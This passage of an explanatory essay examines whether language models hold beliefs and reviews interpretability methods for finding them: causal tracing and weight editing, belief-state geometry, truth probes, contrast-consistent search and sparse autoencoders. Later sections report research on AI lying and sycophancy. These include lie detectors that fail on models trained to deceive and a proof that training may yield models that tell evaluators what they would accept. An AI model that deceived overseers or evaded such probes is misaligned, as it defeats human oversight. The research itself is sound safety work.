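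A representation can meet each of these conditions to different degrees. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, but we still count them as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold, but they say that the better a representation meets the conditions, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They also think the conditions have to work together. The accuracy condition rules out the world where Lyon is the capital. The use condition rules out a by-product that merely matches the truth, like the screen that Stich imagined in his head. Use isn't enough by itself, because a model also uses its count of the characters in a line.

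The list has no condition about how beliefs change. On the standard Bayesian view, when someone learns that *E* is true, their new confidence in a claim should equal their old confidence in it given *E*. Herrmann and Levinstein leave this out because philosophers disagree about such rules and because techniques for probing beliefs over time are undeveloped. But with no such condition, the travel assistant's assumption about late flights might meet all four conditions on the list without being a belief, if the flights really do leave late.

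### Which account the conditions presuppose

The conditions fit the intrinsic account best, since they apply to a representation inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity in particular goes against the spirit of accounts on which belief doesn't require inner representations. A model might answer every question sensibly using a hundred unrelated mechanisms. An interpretivist would say that it has beliefs, but it would fail the uniformity condition.

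The conditions still depend partly on interpreters, because Herrmann and Levinstein want the representation to be useful to the people who study it. They call uniformity a pragmatic condition and say that what satisfies it depends on the available methods. Researchers who can look only for a single direction might find nothing uniform in a network, while later researchers with better tools might find a more complicated code that works for every subject. The network would then meet a condition it had previously failed, even though its weights and activations had not changed.

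On the intrinsic account, better tools can't give a network beliefs it didn't have before. Someone who holds that account can still use uniformity as a guide to which beliefs researchers can find, but should take a failure of uniformity less seriously than a failure of use.

### Facts stored in the weights

If a network's standing beliefs are in its weights, a natural candidate for such a belief is a stored association between a subject and a fact about it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looks for these associations with causal tracing, a method that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

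In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers record its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model get the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run. The importance of that activation is then

effect = probability of "Seattle" with noise and the restored activation − probability of "Seattle" with noise alone.

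Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of these points. Most of the effect came from the small neural networks inside the middle layers, and little from attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that these small networks look up facts about a subject when the model finishes reading the subject's name.

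They tested this by editing the weights. They treated one matrix in a middle layer as a memory that returns one vector, the value, when it receives another, the key. The key was the activation for the subject's name, and they chose the new value to make the model give the new answer. They then altered the matrix to return the new value for that key while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

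One edit changed Pierre Curie's field in the model from physics to medicine. The model then wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine, so the edit had evidently changed more than a single memorised sentence. It did not move the physicist Robert Millikan into medicine.

But the edits worked in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. The GPT-J model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome had the same limitation. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) finds that such edits also carry over poorly to synonyms, and concludes that they change "at-times brittle patterns of token expression" more than knowledge. The stored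 association is not very coherent by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the success of the edits confirmed, as it seemed to, that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J individually and edited each one at several layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that researchers usually edited, but at every layer they tried except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

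The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues then tried related tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, but tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that this happens because layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so a strong enough edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Similarly, an editor can correct a newspaper story at several stages before it is printed, and a successful correction doesn't show where the mistake came from. They still think that causal tracing shows where the activations carry information about a fact, even though it doesn't show where to change what the model says about it.

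These studies used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are tiny by current standards, but the problem Hase and colleagues identified is general. On the intrinsic account, a researcher can make a model output the claim that Curie was a doctor without having found the state that was its belief that he was a physicist. A dispositionalist doesn't need to find that state and can just ask how fully the edited model behaves as though Curie were a doctor. Judging by the reversed sentences, it does so only partly.

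### Probabilities over hidden states

In probability theory, a "belief state" is a probability distribution over things an observer can't see directly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers. They assumed a hidden process generates the training data by moving between states and producing a token at each move. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer must track how likely the process is to be in each state.

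One of their examples is a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Call its three stages Zero, One and Random. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each stage a probability of ⅓. Suppose the first digit is 1. Stage One always produces a 1 and is followed by Random, while Random produces a 1 half the time and is followed by Zero. The observer should therefore give

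Random next: ⅓ × 1 = ⅓

Zero next: ⅓ × ½ = ⅙

Dividing each probability by their total, ½, gives ⅔ for Random and ⅓ for Zero. If the next digit is 0, the same calculation gives ½ for Zero and ½ for One. The general rule is to multiply each stage's old probability by the chance that it produces the observed token and moves to a given new stage, add the results for each new stage, and rescale the sums so they total 1.

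After seeing "10", the observer thinks that the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so does a newcomer who has seen nothing. But after one more digit, the first observer will know exactly which stage comes next, while the newcomer will still be unsure. The two belief states differ even though they lead to the same prediction for the next digit, so distinguishing them helps a network predict well over a long text.

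Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on data from a different three-state process and calculated the ideal belief state for every possible input. They then used linear regression to predict these belief states from the network's 64-number activations. The ideal states form an intricate fractal when plotted as points, and the regression recovered almost the same fractal. It still did so when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression no longer recovered the fractal.

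Shai and colleagues also tested a process with 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. The network represented these states differently. The distances between its representations closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). This time the pattern appeared only when they combined the activations from all the layers.

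These belief states are coherent by definition, because the probabilities sum to 1. Their definition also includes the rule about evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein leave out. But Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network uses these states to update. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token. For ordinary language, they expect a full belief state would have too many dimensions to fit in the residual stream, so a model could hold at most a compressed version.

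Such a state also differs from an ordinary belief in its content. The hidden states behind human writing include facts about the writer, and Shai and colleagues suggest that a model has to infer from the text what sort of user it is dealing with. A model reading a confused schoolchild's essay might assign a high probability to the writer believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. That could be an excellent belief state for predicting the essay, but it leaves open which city the model itself takes to be the capital.

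### Finding a truth direction

A truth direction is closer to the internal tag that Herrmann and Levinstein describe. If a network has one, it runs through activation space from sentences the network treats as false to sentences it treats as true. Like the belief box, it could supply only the attitude part of a propositional attitude.

The simplest way to look for it is a supervised linear probe. Researchers collect activations *x* for sentences that they have labelled as true or false, and adjust a list of weights *w* and a number *b* until

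*p* = σ(*w · x* + *b*)

is close to 1 for the true sentences and close to 0 for the false ones. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This method assumes that the researchers know the right answers, that a flat boundary in activation space can separate true from false, and that nothing else distinguishes the two groups of sentences.

An even simpler method, difference of means, takes the average activation for the true sentences and subtracts the average for the false ones. Suppose that activations contained only two numbers, with these invented values:

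- "Paris is the capital of France" (true): (5, 4)
- "Snow is white" (true): (7, 2)
- "Lyon is the capital of France" (false): (1, 1)
- "Snow is green" (false): (3, 1)

The true sentences average (6, 3) and the false ones (2, 1), so the direction is (6, 3) − (2, 1) = (4, 2). We score a sentence by multiplying its activation by the direction, number by number, and adding the results. The point halfway between the two averages is (4, 2), which scores 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 20. If a fifth sentence, "Peas are green", has the activation (5, 1), it scores 5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 22. This is above the midpoint's score of 20, so the method classifies the sentence as true.

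Difference of means also needs labels, and it assumes that the true and false sentences differ on average mainly in truth. If the true sentences were also longer, the direction would point partly towards length. The method is less able than a fitted probe to fit small accidental differences between the training sentences, because it doesn't search for the boundary that makes the fewest mistakes.

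Both methods depend on the researchers' own opinion of what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method intended to avoid this dependence. It uses two versions of each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". One version must be true and the other false, even if nobody knows which.

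The two versions also differ in their last word. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then look for a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and that makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

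The first term measures inconsistency. Since exactly one version is true, the two probabilities should sum to 1. The second term measures lack of confidence, because it is small only if the probe gives at least one version a probability near 0. For the pair 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is

(0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

For 0.5 and 0.5, it is

(0.5 − 0.5)² + 0.5² = 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Without the second term, a probe that always answered 0.5 would count as a perfect solution, because it would be perfectly consistent. The second term alone isn't enough either, because a probe that always answered 0 would satisfy it completely, though the first term would then be 1.

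Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the loss. A probe that gave 0.2 and 0.9 to every pair in the example would also have a loss of 0.05, so the loss doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever reading was more accurate, so their figures rely on the right answers for that one choice.

Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. On the same average, the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a supervised probe was right 83.7% of the time. So contrast-consistent search missed a good deal of information in the activations about the right answers.

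Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This clearly affected one model, UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA's drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from imitating errors despite knowing the answers.

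The method assumes that the model evaluates whether the text is true while reading it, and that truth is what most distinguishes the two versions once the effect of the last word is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that some other feature may distinguish them more. If every question came with the user's opinion, one version in each pair would agree with the user and the other wouldn't, so a probe for agreement could reach a loss of zero. Contrast-consistent search needs no answer key because it relies on coherence alone, so it has the weakness that Herrmann and Levinstein found in coherence.

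### From concepts to a log of attitudes

All these methods require researchers to choose the sentences or questions in advance. Chalmers wants a more open-ended method, which he calls thought logging. It would take the computational facts about an AI system, and perhaps facts about its environment, and produce a running list of the system's propositional attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

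Chalmers compares this to a problem that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974. Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers have nearly all the equivalent facts about a neural network. They still lack a complete theory of how such facts determine the content of a state. Chalmers thinks such a theory will probably have to consider both what information a state carries and how the system uses it. Probes rely mainly on information, while causal tracing relies almost entirely on use.

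A complete log may be impossible because having one belief arguably means having endless others. For example, a system that believes there are eight planets arguably also believes there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Chalmers suggests recording only the active attitudes, or letting people search for the ones that interest them.

Sparse autoencoders are the most open-ended method he considers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate two-layer network that learns to reproduce an activation after passing it through a very wide middle layer, in which nearly every unit has to be zero. If it succeeds, it has broken the activation down into a few parts:

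activation ≈ (strength of unit 1 × direction 1) + (strength of unit 2 × direction 2) + …, with nearly all strengths equal to zero.

This assumes that the network builds its activations from a few meaningful parts at a time. Researchers don't have to specify the parts in advance, but they do have to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet. Only around 100 of the units were active at a time. One unit responded mainly to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, though it sometimes responded to other bridges. When the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the Golden Gate Bridge obsessively. Just under half of the units seemed to be interpretable, but the interpretations came from Claude itself. Another unit was active when Claude was being sycophantic.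 People can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so this unit may correspond to a behavior rather than a concept.

A log of active units would mostly list concepts, which don't identify a proposition. The same concepts would presumably be active for "Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France" and "Greg lives in France and Maria lives in Italy", so a researcher still has to find out how the model connects each person to a country.

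Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on this in 2024. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe matched each name with its country, using an earlier finding that connected items have similar values in a particular part of activation space. Together, the probes could produce the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers considers the method suggestive but far from open-ended, because someone has to train a probe for each kind of item in advance.

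It also doesn't identify the model's attitude to the proposition. These probes, like the one in the story about the jug of almond milk, recover only what is true in the world a text describes. None of the methods Chalmers considers clearly detects goals or degrees of confidence, though he thinks some units in a sparse autoencoder might encode them. The reasoning that some models write out before answering has the advantage of already being in sentences, sometimes with the attitude stated. But it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer and leaves a lot out.

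Even a good log wouldn't necessarily be a list of beliefs. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers allows "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat could then have a log, with entries for its representation that the room is at 60 degrees and its goal of 70. Someone checking whether a system has beliefs in a stricter sense could start from such a log, but would still have to apply a test like Herrmann and Levinstein's to each entry.

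A researcher might try to combine these methods, using Feng and colleagues' probes to find the proposition and a truth direction to find the attitude. For the sentence about Greg, the researcher might conclude that the model judges that he lives in Italy. This conclusion would be wrong if the direction showed only that the sentence is true in the story, or that the user believes it. If the model was considering two propositions at once, it would also be unclear which one the direction applied to, because the direction doesn't specify a proposition.

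## Testing whether the representation tracks truth

Separating "Paris is the capital of France" from "Lyon is the capital of France" is an easy test for a probe. The conditions of accuracy and uniformity together require that the same probe, read in the same way, also separate true from false sentences on subjects, in sentence forms and in languages that its training data left out. Probes that fail to do this have usually learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

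### A classifier that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built an early truth probe from 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the sentences from tables, pairing a name with a property from its own row for a true sentence ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and from another row for a false one ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They trained the probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

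The probe on a middle layer of Llama 2 7B was right 83% of the time on average, from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. A probe on the best layer of OPT-6.7b was right 71% of the time. The same kind of classifier was right only 54% of the time when it used sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model. Asking OPT-6.7b whether the sentences were true, after showing it a few labelled examples, also gave about 54% accuracy. So the activations of the two newer models carried information about truth that transferred from one topic to another.

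Azaria and Mitchell also considered whether the classifier was only measuring the probability the model assigned to each sentence. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a far higher probability than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", partly because the first is shorter, but the classifier scored the first at 0.03 and the second at 0.90. However, only two of the sentences in this comparison contained a negation, and both were false. A classifier that treated every negation as a sign of falsehood would also have classified those two correctly.

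Levinstein and Herrmann ran the missing test in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), a year before they proposed the four conditions. They rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, trying three of its layers, and gave it negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

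| Test sentences | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences, with no negated versions in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, after training on the originals and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The results in the middle row are more informative than chance results would be. Reversing the verdicts of a classifier that is wrong 63% of the time would make it right 63% of the time, so it must have found something correlated with truth, and negation must have reversed the correlation. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not much beyond them.

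### One direction for truth and another that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why negation turns the verdicts around. They recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B at the last token of each statement and found that two directions accounted for most of the difference between true and false. The general truth direction, *G*, points from false to true for every statement. The second direction, *P*, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones. Leaving out the average activation for the topic, which all its statements share, their model is:

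true affirmative = *G* + *P*

false affirmative = −*G* − *P*

true negated = *G* − *P*

false negated = −*G* + *P*

Suppose that *G* and *P* are perpendicular and have lengths of 1 and 1.5 (invented values). Then *G · G* = 1, *P · P* = 2.25 and *G · P* = 0. A difference-of-means probe that has seen only affirmative statements will point along *G* + *P*, and its scores will be:

true affirmative: (*G* + *P*) · (*G* + *P*) = 1 + 2.25 = 3.25

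true negated: (*G* + *P*) · (*G* − *P*) = 1 − 2.25 = −1.25

False affirmative statements score −3.25, so the dividing line is at 0, and the probe classifies the true negated statement as false. A false negated statement scores 1.25, so the probe classifies it as true. The probe is therefore right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one. Real activations vary much more than this, which is why Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers were wrong only somewhat more than half the time.

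If the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, *P* cancels out. The average of the true statements is then *G*, the average of the false ones is −*G*, and the probe points along *G* alone. This may also explain why extra training helped Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers so little. When they tested negated facts, they had added 550 negated sentences to roughly 16,000 others, almost all of them affirmative. (Their classifiers were not linear, so the arithmetic applies to them only loosely.)

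Bürger and colleagues got much better results with balanced training data. Their classifier was 94% accurate on topics it had not seen, and an ordinary linear probe trained on the same data reached 95%, so the data seem to have mattered more than the method. After training only on simple English statements, their classifier also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and did nearly as well in German as in English. It was 98% accurate on comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", where the ordinary probe averaged 90% and varied widely between training runs. Five other models had a similar pair of directions.

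This is good evidence of uniformity for short factual statements, but probes can also find cues other than truth in the activations. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. So some cues correlate with truth only within a topic, and a probe trained on narrow data may rely on them. Wording may matter too. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applies probes to transformed versions of statements and argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. If that is right, a direction that works for "The city of Bhopal is in India" could become less reliable when the same fact appears in an unusual form.

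The classifier's 94% accuracy on lies, reported at the start, applies only to replies that one of the researchers judged to be clear lies or clearly truthful. These were 104 of the 208 replies that Llama-3-8B produced in scenarios such as selling a house with termites. On lies that he considered ambiguous, such as admitting to "a minor issue" with termites a year ago, accuracy was 59%. The model also lied mainly when the scenario gave it a reason to, so a probe could do well by detecting the reason. Bürger and colleagues checked this on honest replies given despite such a reason. The classifier was right about 82% of the time, but there were only six of these replies.

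### Properties that go with truth

Negation is the easiest confusion to find, but there are others. Levinstein and Herrmann list eleven properties, such as being accepted by scientists, that could be mistaken for truth on the original sentences. More varied training sentences can rule out some of these but can't easily rule out all of them, because the sentences researchers can confidently label are mostly ones on which experts and textbooks agree.

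Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, was meant to avoid this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on LLaMA 30b using pairs of a sentence and its negation. In one layer its loss fell to 0.003, close to the minimum of zero, but it was right only 57% of the time. It gave the plain sentences an average score of 0.99 and the negated ones 0.01. About half of each group were true, so it had learned to recognise negation, even though the method first subtracts each group's average activation, which should have hidden that difference. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in the same year that the method can pick out a character's opinion as easily as the truth, much as it can pick out agreement with the user.

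A classifier may also be detecting plausibility instead of truth. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 sentences making factual claims, of which 49% were true. Their classifier labeled about 70% of them true, and they suspected that it was labeling anything that sounded plausible as true. Raising the score threshold for that label increased the best layer's accuracy from 64% to 71%, so the scores did contain some further information about truth.

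A researcher who suspects a particular rival needs sentences on which it and truth give different answers:

| What the probe may be following | Test material that would separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| Common opinion | Popular misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon |
| Plausibility | True sentences that sound wrong, such as "Oxford University is older than the Aztec Empire" |
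| Expert consensus | Questions that no expert has considered but the model can work out, such as the product of two random numbers |
| What a human judge would say | Computer code with a bug that reviewers miss but that appears when someone runs it |
| A user's or character's opinion | The same facts, with opinions assigned at random |
| Obedience to instructions | Prompts that tell the model to give the wrong answer |

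The model must also know the right answer in each case. If it shares the misconception about the Great Wall, a probe that marks the sentence as true may be detecting either common opinion or the model's own belief.

### When the model plays a character

Recent tests have used the last two kinds of material in the table. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger (2026), had three models play fifteen characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The models also answered the same questions as ordinary assistants. A probe could tell the two sets of answers apart just by detecting the instructions to play a character, so the researchers also put the truthful answers after those instructions, as though the flat-earther had said that the earth is round.

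They measured how often a probe gives a true answer a higher score than a false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks the false answer higher scores 0. When both answers came from the character, a probe trained on plain statements, as in Bürger and colleagues' earlier work, scored 0.61 on Llama 3.3 70B. A version trained on statements in chat format scored 0.89. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) had introduced a probe that reads a model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. This probe scored 0.90 when each answer followed its original instructions and 0.33 when both followed the character's, so in the second case it tended to rank the character's falsehoods above the facts.

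To find out what the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues made three small datasets, each of which set truth against a different rival:

- Likelihood: the prompt contained wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, so that the model was more likely to give one.
- A character's opinion: the model played someone who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who might or might not say so.
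- Obedience: the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]".

The plain-statement probe and its chat version scored 0.98 and 1 on the likelihood test, but only 0.07 and 0.11 on the obedience test. A probe that works on unfamiliar topics, negation and German can therefore still rate "[11]" above "(13)" as the answer to 7 + 6. All but one of the other earlier probes failed in the same way, and the exception did badly on the remaining tests. A teacher might also mark "(13)" wrong, so the probes may be detecting something like whether a reply is acceptable, which usually requires it to be true but also requires it to follow instructions.

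Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts together with questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.98 on the characters and 1 on all three of the smaller tests. The perfect scores were expected, as the researchers acknowledge, because they had designed the training data to remove those confusions. The result on the characters is more impressive. Passing the smaller tests doesn't guarantee a high score on the characters. On the newest of the three models, Cooney's probe passed those tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the characters.

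A probe's success at detecting lies that a model was told to tell is weak evidence that it would work on a model that had learned to deceive. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney tested several kinds of lie detector on thirteen models trained to lie, whose written reasoning revealed what they took to be true. The results are given as balanced accuracy, which counts lies and honest statements equally, so that guessing gives 0.5. For the methods that read activations or word probabilities, the median fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on the original models, when a prompt told them to lie, to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

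### What feedback on answers can't guarantee

The people who most want a belief detector want to use it on questions they can't answer themselves. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result about training a model to answer such questions honestly. In one of their examples, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. If she labels every training example correctly, a model that reports whether the code works will get a perfect score, but so will one that reports whether she would think it works. The two models give different answers only for code with a bug too subtle for her to notice, and the training set contains no such code.

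Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that the model considers most probable, given what it observes. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that its evaluator would accept. Their main theorem is that training may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and if the training method does not favor any of the models that do equally well in training.

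A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern a model can learn, every model that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator, because an honest model would lose reward whenever the evaluator was wrong. The engineer in the example would teach the model to overlook the same bugs she does.

The main theorem shows only that training of this kind can't guarantee an honest model, not that honest models are impossible or even rare. A method that favoured simple models would violate the second assumption. It might then favour honesty, or simulation if the engineer's opinion were easier to compute than the truth about the code. The proofs also assume that the developers and the model describe the world with the same variables, and that the model is not mistaken about what it observes. If the model had concepts that its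 developers lacked, it wouldn't always be clear what counted as an honest answer to their questions.

The theorem concerns feedback that depends only on what a model does, so it doesn't apply directly to probes, which read activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to improve feedback. But a probe trained on human labels faces a similar ambiguity. If every label is correct, a probe for truth and a probe for what the labeller would say make the same predictions on the labelled sentences. Fitting will tend to find whichever property is easier to read from the activations. That could well be truth, but high accuracy on those sentences doesn't show that it is.

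### When the model is wrong

A perfect truth detector would also be a poor belief detector, because beliefs can be false. If a model is right about 90 sentences out of 100 and wrong about the other ten, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would be 90% accurate. Any accuracy above that would require the probe to misreport some of the model's beliefs, rising to ten of them at 100%.

A probe could be more accurate than the beliefs of the model it reads. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what his uncle tells him, but they are not his uncle's opinions. Similarly, if a model's errors follow a pattern, a probe trained on true labels can learn to correct them. Training encourages this because it penalizes the probe for correctly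 reading a false belief.

Levinstein and Herrmann also cite Jacqueline Harding's view that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it can misrepresent that property. Dretske's bacterium met this condition when a magnet sent it the wrong way. To show that a network's representation of truth meets the condition, researchers need cases in which the model is wrong and the representation is wrong in the same way.

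Researchers can't tell from a probe's accuracy alone whether it misread a model's beliefs or the model didn't know the truth. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was much less accurate on chemical elements than on cities, and they suspected that the models' training text covered elements less. If so, the probe may have read the models' beliefs equally well on both subjects, and the models may have been wrong or undecided about elements more often.

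Some labels are also wrong. Bürger and colleagues give "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S." as an example of the statements their classifier handled badly. The dataset labels it true, but Sundback, who developed the modern zip fastener, emigrated from Sweden and spent most of his career in Pennsylvania. A probe that classified the statement as false would be scored as wrong, although its answer would be correct and may also match the model's belief.

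Labels for a belief detector should therefore match what the model takes to be true. Von Klinski and colleagues partly achieve this by defining a model's "default belief" as the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They check for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. Someone who holds the relational account could accept this as a rough definition of belief. On the intrinsic account, it is only evidence of an inner belief state, because training might have taught the assistant to repeat a claim that the rest of the network treats as false.

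Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question on which the model's default belief was wrong, because they wanted to test whether probes could recover what the model knew. In the remaining data, default belief and truth always match, so even a perfect score can't show whether a probe tracks belief or truth.

The discarded questions would make a better test. Suppose a model, as an assistant, consistently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Researchers could have it play a geography teacher who knows that the capital is Canberra, and apply the probe to both answers. A probe that tracks the truth, the teacher's opinion or the model's next words should favour Canberra, while a probe for the model's own belief should still favour Sydney.

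## Testing whether the network uses the representation and keeps it consistent

If a probe did keep favouring Sydney while the model played the geography teacher, the activations would contain information about the model's usual answer. But the rest of the network might not use that information, just as Stich's tiny screen could be perfectly accurate and still play no part in his thinking.

Networks often carry unused information, because later layers don't always remove what earlier ones added. A powerful probe can also compute something that the network never computes. If the activations represent two numbers but not whether their product is even, a probe that is itself a small neural network could learn to work that out.

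*COMPASS* (2026) studies individual attention heads, the parts of each layer's attention mechanism that work in parallel. The method finds a direction that separates a model's correct attempts at a problem from its incorrect ones, then changes the activations of individual heads along it. A probe can read this signal from many heads, but changing it affects the model's answer in only a few of them, so probing alone would overcount the heads that the model uses.

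### Changing an activation and watching the output

The usual intervention adds a vector to an activation. In the invented example of the difference-of-means method, the truth direction was (4, 2) and the activation for "Lyon is the capital of France" was (1, 1). Adding them gives

(1, 1) + (4, 2) = (5, 3),

which scores 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 26. That is above the midpoint of 20, so the probe now classifies the sentence as true. This result follows from the arithmetic and is no evidence about the network. The evidence comes from what the later layers do with the new activation.

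Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model helping someone save money on a record player, which one shop sells for $50 while another sells a similar one for $75. If researchers shift the model's activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false", a model that uses this representation should recommend the $75 player and say that it is cheaper. The stated reason matters because, if the model recommended the more expensive player for its sound, the intervention would have changed something other than how the model compares the prices.

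A convincing result might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Edit to the activation | Recommends the $75 player as cheaper | Names the capital of France correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| Along the truth direction | 70% | 98% |
| Same size, random direction | 2% | 98% |
| Along the truth direction, ten times larger | 20% | 30% |

If the random edit had worked as well as the chosen one, the model might simply be easy to confuse. The question about France checks for general damage, which the largest edit causes.

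Even a modest edit can produce an activation that no text would. In *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, which reproduces work by Sarfati and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B reads a list of random whole numbers and predicts the next one. As the experimenter varies one property of the numbers' distribution, the model's activations trace a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line between two points on the curve takes it off the curve. On a circle of radius 1, for example, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is only about 0.7 from the centre. A model's output from an activation off the curve is poor evidence of how it uses the activations that text produces.

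### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Testing whether a network uses a representation is easier when it represents a board game, because the rules determine what should follow from a change to the representation. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello. The model's vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square that players can fill. Its training data were lists of moves from about 140,000 real games and from millions that a program had generated. The data did not include boards or a statement of the rules.

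In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Knowing the current colour of every disc therefore helps to predict legal moves, but the list of moves doesn't give these colours.

Li and colleagues trained 64 small neural networks as probes, one per square, to read from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) gives the probes' error rate as 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2% on a network with random weights. The second rate shows how much the probes could work out by themselves, and the difference between the two rates reflects what training the network added.

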